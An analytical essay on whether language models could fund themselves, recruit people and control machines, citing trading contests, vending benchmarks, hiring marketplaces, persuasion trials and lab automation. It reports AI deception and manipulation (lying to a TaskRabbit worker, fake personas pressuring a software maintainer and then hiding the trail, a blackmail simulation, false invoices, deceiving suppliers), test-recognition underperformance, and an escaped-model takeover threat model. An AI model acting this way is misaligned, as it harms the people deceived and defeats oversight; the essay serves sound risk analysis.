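With *Project Vend*, Anthropic began testing in 2025 whether a model could earn money as well as spend it. In the first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, were to make a profit on goods from wholesalers, with a warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, take notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging service. It lost money, partly because employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes for much less than they had cost.

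Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that weeks with a loss largely disappeared after the company switched to newer models and gave them better tools, including a record of what each item had cost. Making the agent check prices and delivery times before quoting them was among the most useful changes. Adding a second agent as chief executive helped less. The second agent cut discounts by about 80 per cent, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds.

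People approved that shop's purchases, delivered the goods and stocked the shelves, and the customers were Anthropic's own staff, who enjoyed dealing with it. One employee had to stop the agents from agreeing to a fixed-price contract for onions, which a 1958 American law forbids. When the Wall Street Journal tried the system in its newsroom with a starting balance of $1,000, the AI ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin, according to Futurism. Its profits in Anthropic's offices are therefore weak evidence of how it would do among customers trying to exploit it.

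Andon Market is a harder test because it has to attract customers from the street. After about five months, it had just over $60,000 of its original $100,000 left, according to etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026). The shop had taken in about $20,000 and owed Anthropic about the same amount for using Claude. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally sells for $25. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000* reported that the shop was "down $62,000" after four months, which would leave $38,000.

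The loss was probably larger than even the higher balance implies. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) gives the rent as $7,500 a month, or $37,500 over five months. The budget plus sales, minus the rent and the AI bill, comes to $62,500, before any wages or stock. If etailment's figures are right, somebody must have paid some of the shop's costs from another account.

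### Simulated profit and real profit

Models do much better when the customers are simulated. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It looks for suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a $2 daily fee. Some suppliers try to cheat it, others go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average final balance, $15,515.

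According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would reach roughly $63,000. The best model earned about a quarter of that. The top score has been rising by $822 a month, and at that rate it would take nearly five more years to reach the human estimate.

Some of the simulated profit came from behaviour that might be costly in a real business. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments. A real supplier could stop delivering or sue the owner.

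A simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in one, the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026). The model recognised the test and remembered details from the paper describing it. It suspected complaints and supplier failures were traps, and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices.

In late 2026, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google with real money. Each model devised and started five online businesses. All 15, which included a translation service and a printer of funeral programmes, lost money, at an average of $183 each, and together they made 12 sales. The trial lasted 77 hours and each business began with $1,000, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026), an AI-written summary that reports the same average losses as Andon Labs.

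Few human-run businesses would make a profit in their first three days either, so the losses alone do not prove much. Ranking the models by losses is also misleading, because OpenAI's model lost the least, $89 per business, but sold nothing, while Anthropic's lost $203 per business and made 11 of the 12 sales. Over a longer trial, a business that had found a few customers might well overtake one that had only saved its money.

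In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. Most were idle for more than half the time, one of them for more than 40 hours straight. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 invoiced strangers for $12,431 for work it had not done, and the researchers immediately cancelled the invoices. The agents spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost about $2,800. An agent that had to pay for its own computing would have used up its $300 before the 72 hours were over.

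Demand probably explains much of the difference between the simulated and real results. A simulated vending machine comes with a location and a steady supply of passers-by. A new website starts with no audience, and even an excellent sales page written by the model may not attract one.

### Could a model get rich by trading?

Trading avoids that problem, because somebody is nearly always willing to buy or sell a widely traded asset. Karnofsky imagines a population of AIs that includes skilled traders, and he expects the AIs to earn enough to rent more hardware.

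The best-known live test so far is Alpha Arena, which the research company Nof1 ran in October and November 2025. Six models received $10,000 each and traded cryptocurrency contracts for just over two weeks, with the same data and instructions. Alibaba's Qwen3 Max gained about 22 per cent and a DeepSeek model gained about 5 per cent. The other four lost money, including GPT-5, which lost more than 60 per cent. The DeepSeek model had more than doubled its money halfway through, but then lost nearly all of that gain.

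Results like these could easily be luck. If six traders have no skill and each has an even chance of finishing ahead, two or more will do so 89 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that a trader has real skill and beats the market by an average of 10 percentage points a year, but the yearly result typically varies by 20 points either way. It would take about 16 years of results for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out chance. A firm that makes thousands of independent trades a day can tell sooner whether it has real skill, but it needs fast connections and expensive data.

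Competition is a bigger problem for Karnofsky's traders. In *The Arithmetic of Active Management* (1991), the economist William Sharpe pointed out that people who try to beat the market must, as a group, earn the market's return before costs and less after costs. One trader can beat the market only if another does worse than it. An open-weight model gives its user little advantage when every rival can download it too. If many copies read the same news and all try to buy at once, the price rises before most of them can profit.

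Vending-Bench shows a similar effect on a small scale. When Andon Labs put GPT-6 Sol, Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 at the same location, each made less money than it had alone. GPT-6 Sol's average fell 27 per cent, from $14,428 to $10,530, though it still finished first.

Skilled trading can make people rich. The Medallion fund, run by the American firm Renaissance Technologies, earned an average of about 66 per cent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, according to Gregory Zuckerman's book *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019). But even at that rate, $10,000 would take nearly 23 years to grow into a billion dollars. Medallion also pays out its profits, because its methods work less well when they are used to invest too much money. A model could start with more if someone gave it the money. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin to Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posted on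 X.

Karnofsky's claim is most plausible for a system far ahead of everyone else's, because rivals could not copy its knowledge until they had a similar system. It is much less plausible for an escaped copy of a model that trading firms already use.

### Money from flawed contracts

A language model might also get money by stealing it, which does not require beating the market. Some programs on blockchains, the shared records behind cryptocurrencies, hold funds and pay them out automatically. If one of these programs, called smart contracts, has a flaw, somebody may be able to take the money. In December 2025, Anthropic published a study in which AI agents looked for such flaws in simulated copies of blockchains, so nobody lost real money. On contracts that criminals had robbed after the models' training data ended, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together produced attacks worth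 $4.6 million.

The agents found far less in contracts with no known flaws. Among 2,849 recent ones, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each found two new weaknesses, worth $3,694 in total. GPT-5's search cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218. The $4.6 million shows how much these models could take from contracts already known to have valuable flaws. The result from the recent contracts is a better guide to what a search would have earned at the time. Better models and cheaper computing would raise the profit, but contract owners can run the same search and fix the flaws first.

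### The cost of one year

To keep running, a model only needs to earn enough to rent its hardware. The table uses Air and colleagues' rental prices from May 2026 to compare one A100, which is enough for a small open-weight model such as Qwen3.6-27B, with the server of eight H100s that a large model may need. A year has 8,760 hours.

| | One A100, small model | Eight H100s, large model |
|---|---|---|
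| Rent per hour | $1 to $2 | $20 to $32 |
| Rent per day | $24 to $48 | $480 to $768 |
| Rent per year | $8,760 to $17,520 | $175,200 to $280,320 |
| Capital needed at a 10% yearly return | $87,600 to $175,200 | $1.75 million to $2.8 million |

The small model's rent is close to the $15,080 an American earns in a year of full-time work at the federal minimum wage. Paying the large model's rent would take the income of a well-paid software engineer. Qwen3 Max's winnings in Alpha Arena, about $2,230, would have paid for the eight-chip server for three to five days.

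GPT-6 Astra's simulated profit of about $15,000 would cover one A100 at most of the prices in that range, but Astra is a closed model and could not run on one. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, made about $7,800 on the same test, enough to pay for 16 days of the eight-chip server at the lower price.

But one server could run many businesses at once. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens (words or parts of words) during a Vending-Bench year, or two to three per second if spread over a real year. An eight-chip server can produce many hundreds per second when it handles requests in parallel. About 23 vending machines as profitable as GLM-5.2's would cover the lower rent, and the server would have plenty of capacity left. Finding 23 good locations and people to stock the machines would be harder than supplying the computation.

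The model also doesn't have to earn the money itself. Running a small model costs $24 to $48 a day, which a hobbyist could pay from an ordinary salary. A criminal who expected to profit from what the model did could also pay for it.

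## Can a language model get people to do physical work?

A language model that can buy a spare part still needs someone to fit it. People do things for others for several reasons, including pay, a convincing argument, a lie, a threat, or loyalty to whoever is asking. Language models have some record of influencing people through all of these except threats. That record is easy to overrate because a human operator often supplied the plan, the money or the accounts.

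### Paying for work

The most famous case dates from early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4. ARC Evals (now METR), a group that tests models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-4 hire a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs. The worker was hired to solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. People retold this as the story of an AI that decided to hire a human and then lied to him.

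ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4 to hire a human, and gave it a TaskRabbit account, a false name and a debit card with $250 on it. GPT-4 had no browser, so a researcher did the typing and clicking and sent back a text version of each page. When the model got stuck, the researcher replaced its next thought with a hint that the worker could solve captchas. GPT-4 wrote the job description, chose the worker and handled the conversation. But the captcha had expired by the time it submitted the worker's last answer, and the researcher ended the test.

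By 2026, AI agents could hire people without a researcher operating the website for them. RentAHuman, which opened that February, lets software advertise jobs and pay people for doing them. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’* (Becher, 2026) mentions tasks such as walking dogs and describing the taste of food. Within two weeks of opening, the site claimed to have 539,000 registered workers.

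RentAHuman had far more people looking for work than jobs to offer them. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) covers the 303 listings that were public on 20 February. One listing can ask for hundreds of workers, and together they advertised 12,049 places at a median price of $25. They drew 50,953 applications, but requesters had filled only 295 places, or about 2 per cent. (The paper also gives 97.4 per cent as the share of listings at least partly filled, which seems to be a slip, because it divides 295 places by 303 listings.) One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a paid job and sent in proof, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. A reporter who spent two days trying to work through the site also earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman*, 2026).

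It is also unclear how many of the employers were AI agents. Mehta and Deshkumar found that 99 of the listings, or 32.7 per cent, came in through channels built for software. People can use those channels too, and agents can post through an ordinary browser, so agents may have posted fewer or more than 99. In *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, YeckehZaare (2026) examined 779 job listings collected on 31 May, 778 from RentAHuman and one from two rival marketplaces combined. The sites labelled the requester as human in 676 cases and as an agent or bot in 72, and those 72 came from only 20 names. Nearly half of the jobs involved physical action, and more than half of the listings had already been withdrawn.

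Even an advert that an agent wrote may have a person behind it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, quotes an agent's advert for somebody to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. RentAHuman says on the website of Y Combinator, a startup investor, that it now uses its marketplace for larger projects, including an AI-managed laundromat. There is still little independent evidence of completed jobs, but the marketplace does show that a great many people are willing to apply for work from an employer that may be a program.

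Ordinary employment provides better evidence. Anthropic's Claude, under the name Luna, runs Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. Claude advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. The employees have kept the shop open for months. At a café that Andon Labs also owns, an agent found a barista by posting adverts, reading CVs and interviewing applicants by phone, according to Fortune (2026).

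Luna has not been an effective manager. KTVU reported problems with staff schedules and large orders that the shop did not need. An employee who had worked there from the start told Pirate Wires it was the easiest job he had ever had, and called his boss "a damn near non-entity". Andon Labs also made the jobs more attractive. According to Fortune, it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so someone who accepts a job from Luna is trusting an identifiable company. An agent without a company behind it would have to earn that trust some other way, perhaps by paying in advance.

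### Winning people over

An agent with no money would have to convince people to help. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 6,923 participants, on how well models can convince people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a policy, discussed it by text with a model or a person without being told which, and rated their agreement again.

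The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight paid hours to prepare, and could win up to £1,000. On a scale of 0 to 100, they moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did. The models moved opinions 4.6 points further than that.

Speed explains much of the difference. The models replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Models restricted to about the same length and pace did no better than debaters with extra coaching. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and whether the claims were true made little difference.

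The fourth experiment measured donations of real money. After a conversation of about ten minutes, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Some talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and others to one of 18 professional fundraisers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the same charity. Compared with people who had chatted about something neutral, those who talked to a fundraiser gave 6.6p more on average, and those who talked to Claude gave 21.3p more, an increase over three times as large. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and detected no effect from either kind of conversation.

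This is good evidence that a model can talk people into a small favour, but it doesn't show that a model could get sustained or illegal help. The participants took seconds to give part of a bonus they had just received to a legal and respectable cause. Someone who agrees to store equipment in a garage has to keep agreeing for weeks, while friends ask about it and the effect of the conversation wears off. A person asked to break the law risks prison by agreeing, and so has a strong reason to find out who is asking. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes. They also paid people to take part in the conversations, whereas anyone can ignore a message from a stranger online.

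The results count against one part of Lee's argument, that an AI is at a disadvantage because it has to rely on text. They don't show he was wrong about meeting in person, because the fundraisers also had to type. A fundraiser on a doorstep might have done much better. The persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so the experiments don't show how a model would compare with a friend.

A British criminal case involved much higher stakes. In December 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail told Sarai, a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen. The chatbot called this "very wise" and later assured him that he could do it. Police arrested Chail after he climbed a wall into royal grounds with a crossbow. According to Krook, the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. But Chail, who was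 mentally ill, already had the plan when he told the chatbot about it, and encouraging him was much easier than persuading a stranger to adopt a new plan would be.

### A parade and a story

On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares credit language models with two gatherings. In one, hundreds of people turned up in Dublin in 2024 to watch a Halloween parade that nobody had organised. Yudkowsky and Soares say a language model caused this "without even trying".

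People wrote most of the Dublin Halloween parade listing and published it, by the website owner's account. He blamed a writer who had reused the listing of an earlier parade, unaware that it was not taking place that year, according to BBC News' *Website owner says Dublin Halloween parade listing a 'mistake'*. The post then spread on TikTok and Instagram. The Irish Post reported that the owner put AI's share of the work at 10 or 20 per cent. He may not be a reliable witness, but his is the most direct account available. The case mainly shows that a crowd will follow a web page that nobody has checked, whoever wrote it, and a language model could certainly write such a page.

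The agents did much more for the other event, an interactive storytelling session. In 2025, the AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, gave several agents the goal of writing a story and sharing it with 100 people in person. They planned the event and invited the public, and about two dozen people came to a San Francisco park. A human volunteer hosted it because someone had to be physically present. The attendees were mostly curious about the experiment, so the novelty of an invitation from an AI probably helped. That novelty will fade as such invitations become common.

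### Lies and threats

The TaskRabbit worker had already created the account and solved one captcha when he jokingly asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. GPT-4 wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal what it was, and it replied that it had a vision impairment. He then solved a second captcha. The lie may have kept him helping for another few minutes, but it was not why he took the job, so it had less effect than people tend to assume.

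In July 2026, an agent tried a much more elaborate deception without anyone telling it to. The AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models on a cybersecurity challenge, with internet access and with the developers' cyber filters turned off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

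In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. Anyone can suggest a change to such a project, but a maintainer has to approve it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several people, and used accounts in their names to try to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When somebody challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code. The agent also sent files directly to people, hoping they would run them. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code in an isolated environment.

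AISI's staff had set the challenge and chosen the permissive conditions. In some runs they had also misworded the task, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. But agents behaved this way in some runs with correct instructions too, and the model itself chose to deceive people. AISI's technical report, in a passage quoted by Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that these people were real. Scientific American also covered the incident, but AISI declined its interview requests, so the public account is mostly AISI's own. AISI says it intends to have METR carry out an independent review.

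One refusal is weak evidence of how often such an attempt would work. Unlike many people, maintainers of public software have learned to be suspicious of strangers who press them to hurry. An agent can also approach hundreds of people with little more effort than approaching one. AISI wrote that in several of the cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert. But the agent wanted the maintainer to approve some code, which takes a click. Getting someone to do a physical job under false pretences would usually take longer and give them more time to have doubts.

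There is much less evidence about threats. The best-known example is a simulation that Anthropic published in 2025, in which Claude Opus 4 read the emails of a fictional company and threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled plans to replace it. The executive was fictional, so the simulation could not test whether a person would give in. Blackmail also gives a real victim a strong motive to help the police.

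### People who take a chatbot's side

Some people have acted on a chatbot's behalf without being asked. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying customers within days. Yudkowsky and Soares write in *If Anyone Builds It* that OpenAI had wanted to replace GPT-4o partly because it flattered people too often. They ask what a model could achieve if it were trying to recruit supporters.

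It is hard to tell from this case. The users wanted to keep a product they liked, much as viewers campaign for a cancelled television series, and complaining on social media takes little effort. Their influence also had limits, since OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 despite further protests. But a model would need only a small fraction of its admirers to do anything difficult. If 100,000 people felt strongly attached to a chatbot and one in a thousand would run errands for it, it would have 100 helpers, who might keep going longer than people paid $25 to do the same.

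The developer could normally see the model's requests to people, because the conversations pass through the developer's servers. This isn't the case when an open-weight model runs on somebody else's computer.

### Can instructions replace skill?

Some physical jobs need a particular skill, such as an electrician's, and willing helpers who lack it are not much use, even in large numbers. For most of these jobs, an agent could hire someone with the skill. The task is harder when everyone who has the skill would refuse, or when such people are too rare to hire, and the agent has to coach someone who is willing but untrained.

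In a 2025 podcast, Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, described an extreme version of this, in which AI systems could do everything except physical work and so directed people who wore earphones and camera glasses. Windows Central's *Anthropic researchers say next-generation AI models will reduce humans to "meat robots"* quotes him calling this "the really scary future". Bricken was speculating, and his colleague Sholto Douglas added that they were not saying AIs would want it. The scenario also assumes that a person who follows good instructions can do what an expert can.

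*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a modest version of that assumption in a randomised trial. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to work through biology tasks, from using a pipette to growing cells and producing a harmless type of virus. Everyone could use the internet, but only half could use language models. That half had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety filters. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

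Three of the tasks made up the core of the trial. Of the 77 people with language models, 4 (5.2 per cent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 people with the internet alone (6.6 per cent). Two more successes in the first group would have reversed the order. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the language-model group's success rate runs from about a quarter of the internet group's rate to 2.6 times it, so the result is compatible with language models seriously hindering people or helping them a lot.

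Other measurements suggest the models helped somewhat. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of people with a model succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without one, although this difference could be due to chance. People with models also got further through the procedures, with a higher share reaching 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the data from all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose that analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

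Participants in both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. This fits Lee's point about unwritten knowledge, since a video can show how gently to mix something when the written protocol gives only the instruction "mix gently". The models also often gave the wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, so some of the failures were unrelated to participants' manual skill. Newer models may well make fewer such mistakes. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result is a poor guide to what models can do in late 2026.

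The trial also gave the models a weaker role than Bricken imagined. Participants decided when to ask for help, and had to describe the problem or upload a photograph. A model watching through camera glasses could interrupt before a mistake ruined a week's work. Nobody knows whether that would be enough for difficult manual work. This kind of help would probably work well for jobs where the main problem is knowing what to do next, such as replacing a part in a machine, and less well for welding, which also takes manual skill.

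An agent could make up for a high failure rate by recruiting more novices. But then more people would know about the project.

### People talk

Sceptics can accept nearly everything above and still doubt that an AI could run a large harmful project through human workers, because employees get curious, compare notes, quit, and sometimes call the police. Lee made this argument about a robot army. A human conspirator has the same problem but can at least meet recruits, judge their character and offer them a share of the result.

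The risk of being reported grows quickly with the number of workers. If each worker has a 1 per cent chance of reporting the project, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does so is about 10 per cent with 10 workers, 63 per cent with 100 and over 99 per cent with 500. Real workers are not independent, since one person's suspicion can spread to the others, or everyone can assume that somebody else has checked. But a project that needs hundreds of people for a year will face many awkward questions, and the AI industry itself depends on far more people than that.

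The cases so far support the sceptics on this point. The TaskRabbit worker asked whether he was talking to a robot, the maintainer refused, and the stranger who received the code took precautions. None of them had special training in spotting AI agents. But the TaskRabbit worker carried on after getting a false answer.

### A harmless part for each person

The usual reply is that workers cannot report what they do not know. Krook compares an AI agent to the mastermind in a heist film, who tells each gang member only what they need to know. One person might buy a component, another might collect a parcel and a third might leave it somewhere, and each job would look ordinary. Under English law, someone who unknowingly carries out part of a crime is an innocent agent, and whoever arranged the crime is responsible. Krook points out that an AI cannot legally have criminal intent either, so there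 may be nobody to convict. He proposes making users and hired workers liable for some well-known risks even if they meant no harm, which would give workers more reason to ask questions.

People have recruited others to do physical work without telling them its real purpose. In 2017, two women killed Kim Jong-nam, the half-brother of North Korea's leader, by smearing a nerve agent on his face at Kuala Lumpur airport. Both said they thought they were taking part in a prank for a video. But the men who organised the attack had recruited them in person, paid them for practice pranks on strangers, and supplied the poison. On a much larger scale, tens of thousands of people at Oak Ridge in Tennessee helped to make uranium for the atomic bomb during the Second World War, most of them without knowing what it was for. They worked for a government, behind fences and under military security, and Soviet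 spies still penetrated the project.

The marketplace studies show that some of the conditions for this already exist online. Mehta and Deshkumar note that workers on RentAHuman see only the description of their own task. Workers can't rely on the site's labels to know who is hiring, because 300 of the 303 listings labelled the requester as human, including every one posted through a software channel. The researchers also found adverts for dubious work, such as creating accounts under false pretences and standing in for somebody else. Seven simple screening rules would have caught 52 listings, only one of them wrongly, so a marketplace could easily block the crudest adverts, but a requester could get round such rules by splitting a project into innocent errands. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters will have to consider combinations of harmless-looking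 steps, but it also warns that the RentAHuman findings need repeating on other sites and at other times.

But these studies looked at adverts, not finished work, so they do not show an agent dividing a harmful project among strangers and getting all the parts back in working order. That takes good management, which has been a weakness of agents so far. Luna had trouble scheduling a handful of shop staff who knew one another and worked in the same place. An agent that keeps its workers apart also stops them from helping each other. If one of them buys the wrong connector, the person who has to fit it cannot phone and ask what happened.

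The agent also has to check whether each job was done. YeckehZaare found requests for photographs in 37 per cent of the listings and for proof of identity in 31 per cent. A worker can send an old photograph, or one of somebody else's work, and an agent with no one at the site may not notice. Each extra check also gives the worker another reason to wonder what the job is for.

The reply therefore works best for small projects. Five strangers who each spend an afternoon on an ordinary errand have little reason to suspect anything, and if one doesn't turn up, the agent can hire another. A delivery driver carrying a sealed box across a city doesn't usually ask what is in it. A workforce of hundreds, by contrast, needs premises, managers and replacements for people who leave, and somebody has to know enough about the whole project to fix it when the parts don't fit.

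## What equipment can a language model operate remotely?

Many machines already take commands from software. People turn up the heating from their phones, and a few staff in a control room run a power station largely by clicking on screens. A language model can send the same commands if somebody connects it to the machine or if it gains access on its own. Using these machines also avoids most of the paying, briefing and checking that hiring people requires.

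### From a line of text to a moving valve

The owner of a greenhouse asks an agent to keep her seedlings at 22 degrees overnight. The model outputs the text "set greenhouse to 22". The harness sends that number through the heating system's program interface (the set of commands it accepts from other programs) to a controller, a small computer wired to the equipment. The controller compares the thermometer reading with the target and, if the greenhouse is too cold, runs a motor that opens a valve to let hot water into the pipes. It then sends the new temperature back to the model by the same route. If the greenhouse is still at 15 degrees an hour later, the model can try another command or message the owner.

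A language model can take over from the person in a control room without being quick or dexterous, because engineers gave the fast work to simple controllers decades ago. Some controllers adjust a motor hundreds of times a second, while a model often takes seconds to produce a command. Controllers also work out how far to open a valve, so the model never has to. But the model can only do what the interface and the machinery allow, so it can't water seedlings by sending commands to a heating system.

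People still do much of the work around such machines. They load the materials, because boxes and bottles vary and a machine that could handle all of them would often cost more than a few hours of wages. They also repair the machines, since faults are irregular and often need someone to reach inside. When a mistake would be expensive or dangerous, a person usually approves the command before it is sent to the controller.

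### Laboratories that take orders

*Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, Coscientist, an agent built on GPT-4 at Carnegie Mellon University. It could search the web, read instrument manuals and write programs for a robot that dispenses liquids. The team asked it to carry out two well-known types of chemical reaction. Coscientist looked up suitable conditions, chose from the chemicals on hand and wrote the robot's program. The first version of the program used a wrong command for the heating unit, so Coscientist consulted the manual and corrected it. Tests detected the intended products. People set out the chemicals and moved the plates between machines by hand.

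In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe a much larger experiment by OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's laboratory in Boston, where robot arms and a track carry plates of tiny samples between machines that dispense, incubate and measure them. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein with an extract from cells instead of living cells. The test protein glows green, so a light reading shows how much of it each mixture produced.

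GPT-5 chose the mixtures. A separate program checked that each design used ingredients the laboratory had, in amounts the machines could dispense. Some designs failed this check, so the team had GPT-5 produce twice as many as were needed. Ginkgo's software turned the accepted designs into machine instructions, the robots carried them out, and the readings went back to GPT-5, which analysed them and designed the next batch. In six rounds over six months, the laboratory tested 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates. (OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the paper's total for the whole project, more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates.) The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40 per cent less than the previous record of $698.

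Besides loading the machines, staff wrote all the protocols that the robots followed. When GPT-5 noted that repeat tests of the same mixture gave very different readings, staff changed the stock solutions to make dispensing more accurate. They bought many of the extra ingredients it suggested. Halfway through, they improved the cell extract and the DNA, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper that reported the previous record. Performance jumped in the next round, and it is impossible to say how much of the jump was due to GPT-5. The $422 figure comes from tests that staff ran by hand in small tubes, and yields on the robots' plates were much lower.

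Smith and colleagues all worked for the two companies, and they report no comparison run by human chemists or older optimisation software. An ordinary program might also have found cheaper mixtures in 29,527 tries. The experiment is better evidence that a model can direct a physical process for months, with staff providing supplies, than that the process needed a language model. Robots dispensed the liquids, so nobody had to coach an untrained person in using a pipette, which had gone badly for many novices in the 2025 laboratory trial.

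With about 160 new mixtures a day, nobody could have reviewed each one carefully, so the checking program did most of what a human approver would have done. It let through two badly flawed plates. In one, GPT-5 had overridden a fixed volume to make room for more ingredients. In the other, a unit error left every sample with only two ingredients. The team then added a rule to prevent the first mistake from recurring. A check like this stops only the errors its programmers thought of, which is acceptable when a missed error just spoils a plate.

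The team also chose not to let GPT-5 write the robots' protocols, so it could change the recipe but not the kind of experiment. Another laboratory might give a model more freedom, but staff would still have to restock the machines.

### Two drives on Mars

In December 2025, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs NASA's Mars rovers from California, used Claude to plan two drives for Perseverance, a car-sized rover. The laboratory's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that the rover covered 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres two days later. Nobody can steer it live, because a signal takes about 20 minutes to reach Mars. Human planners normally study images of the ground and mark a trail of points, and the rover's own software steers around obstacles between them.

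According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave Claude data and advice from years of driving rovers. Claude examined pictures taken from orbit, joined ten-metre segments into a route, revised its work and wrote the commands in the rover's programming language. The engineers then ran the commands through a simulation that tracks more than 500,000 variables. They also made minor changes. The drivers planned one narrow passage more precisely after photographs taken from the ground, which Claude had not seen, showed sand ripples on both sides. JPL's announcement says the AI created the route without input from human planners, which describes Claude's draft better than the plan that went to Mars.

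Checking a plan takes little effort compared with the loss of a rover. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, got stuck in sand for good because nobody could go and dig it out. Claude's two successful drives both followed plans that engineers had corrected, so they are weak evidence of how often Claude would get a rover stuck if nobody checked its plans. They do show that a model can write working commands for an unusual machine. JPL's engineers estimate that using Claude will halve the time they spend planning routes.

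Planning a rover's route suits a language model partly because the rover moves slowly. Perseverance took two and a half hours to drive 246 metres, while a car in traffic may have to brake within a fraction of a second. Controlling a robot body among loose objects and moving people is harder still.

### Office networks and industrial controls

Ginkgo and JPL connected the model to their equipment themselves. A model without permission would have to break in, usually through a company's office network, which carries its email, files and accounts, and its industrial control network, which links the controllers and sensors to the operators' screens. Someone who takes over the office network can steal or destroy a great deal of data, but doesn't necessarily gain control of the physical equipment.

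AISI also measures how far models get on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses that experts arranged in a sequence. The Last Ones simulates an office network and has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company that does commercial research, not a power station.

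| Range and date of report (2026) | Kind of network | Model | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Office, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Office, undefended | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, May | Office, undefended | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower, April | Industrial control, undefended | Claude Mythos Preview | None |
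| Cooling Tower, May | Industrial control, undefended | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy, December | Office, hardened | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy, December | Office, hardened | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy, December | Office, hardened | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

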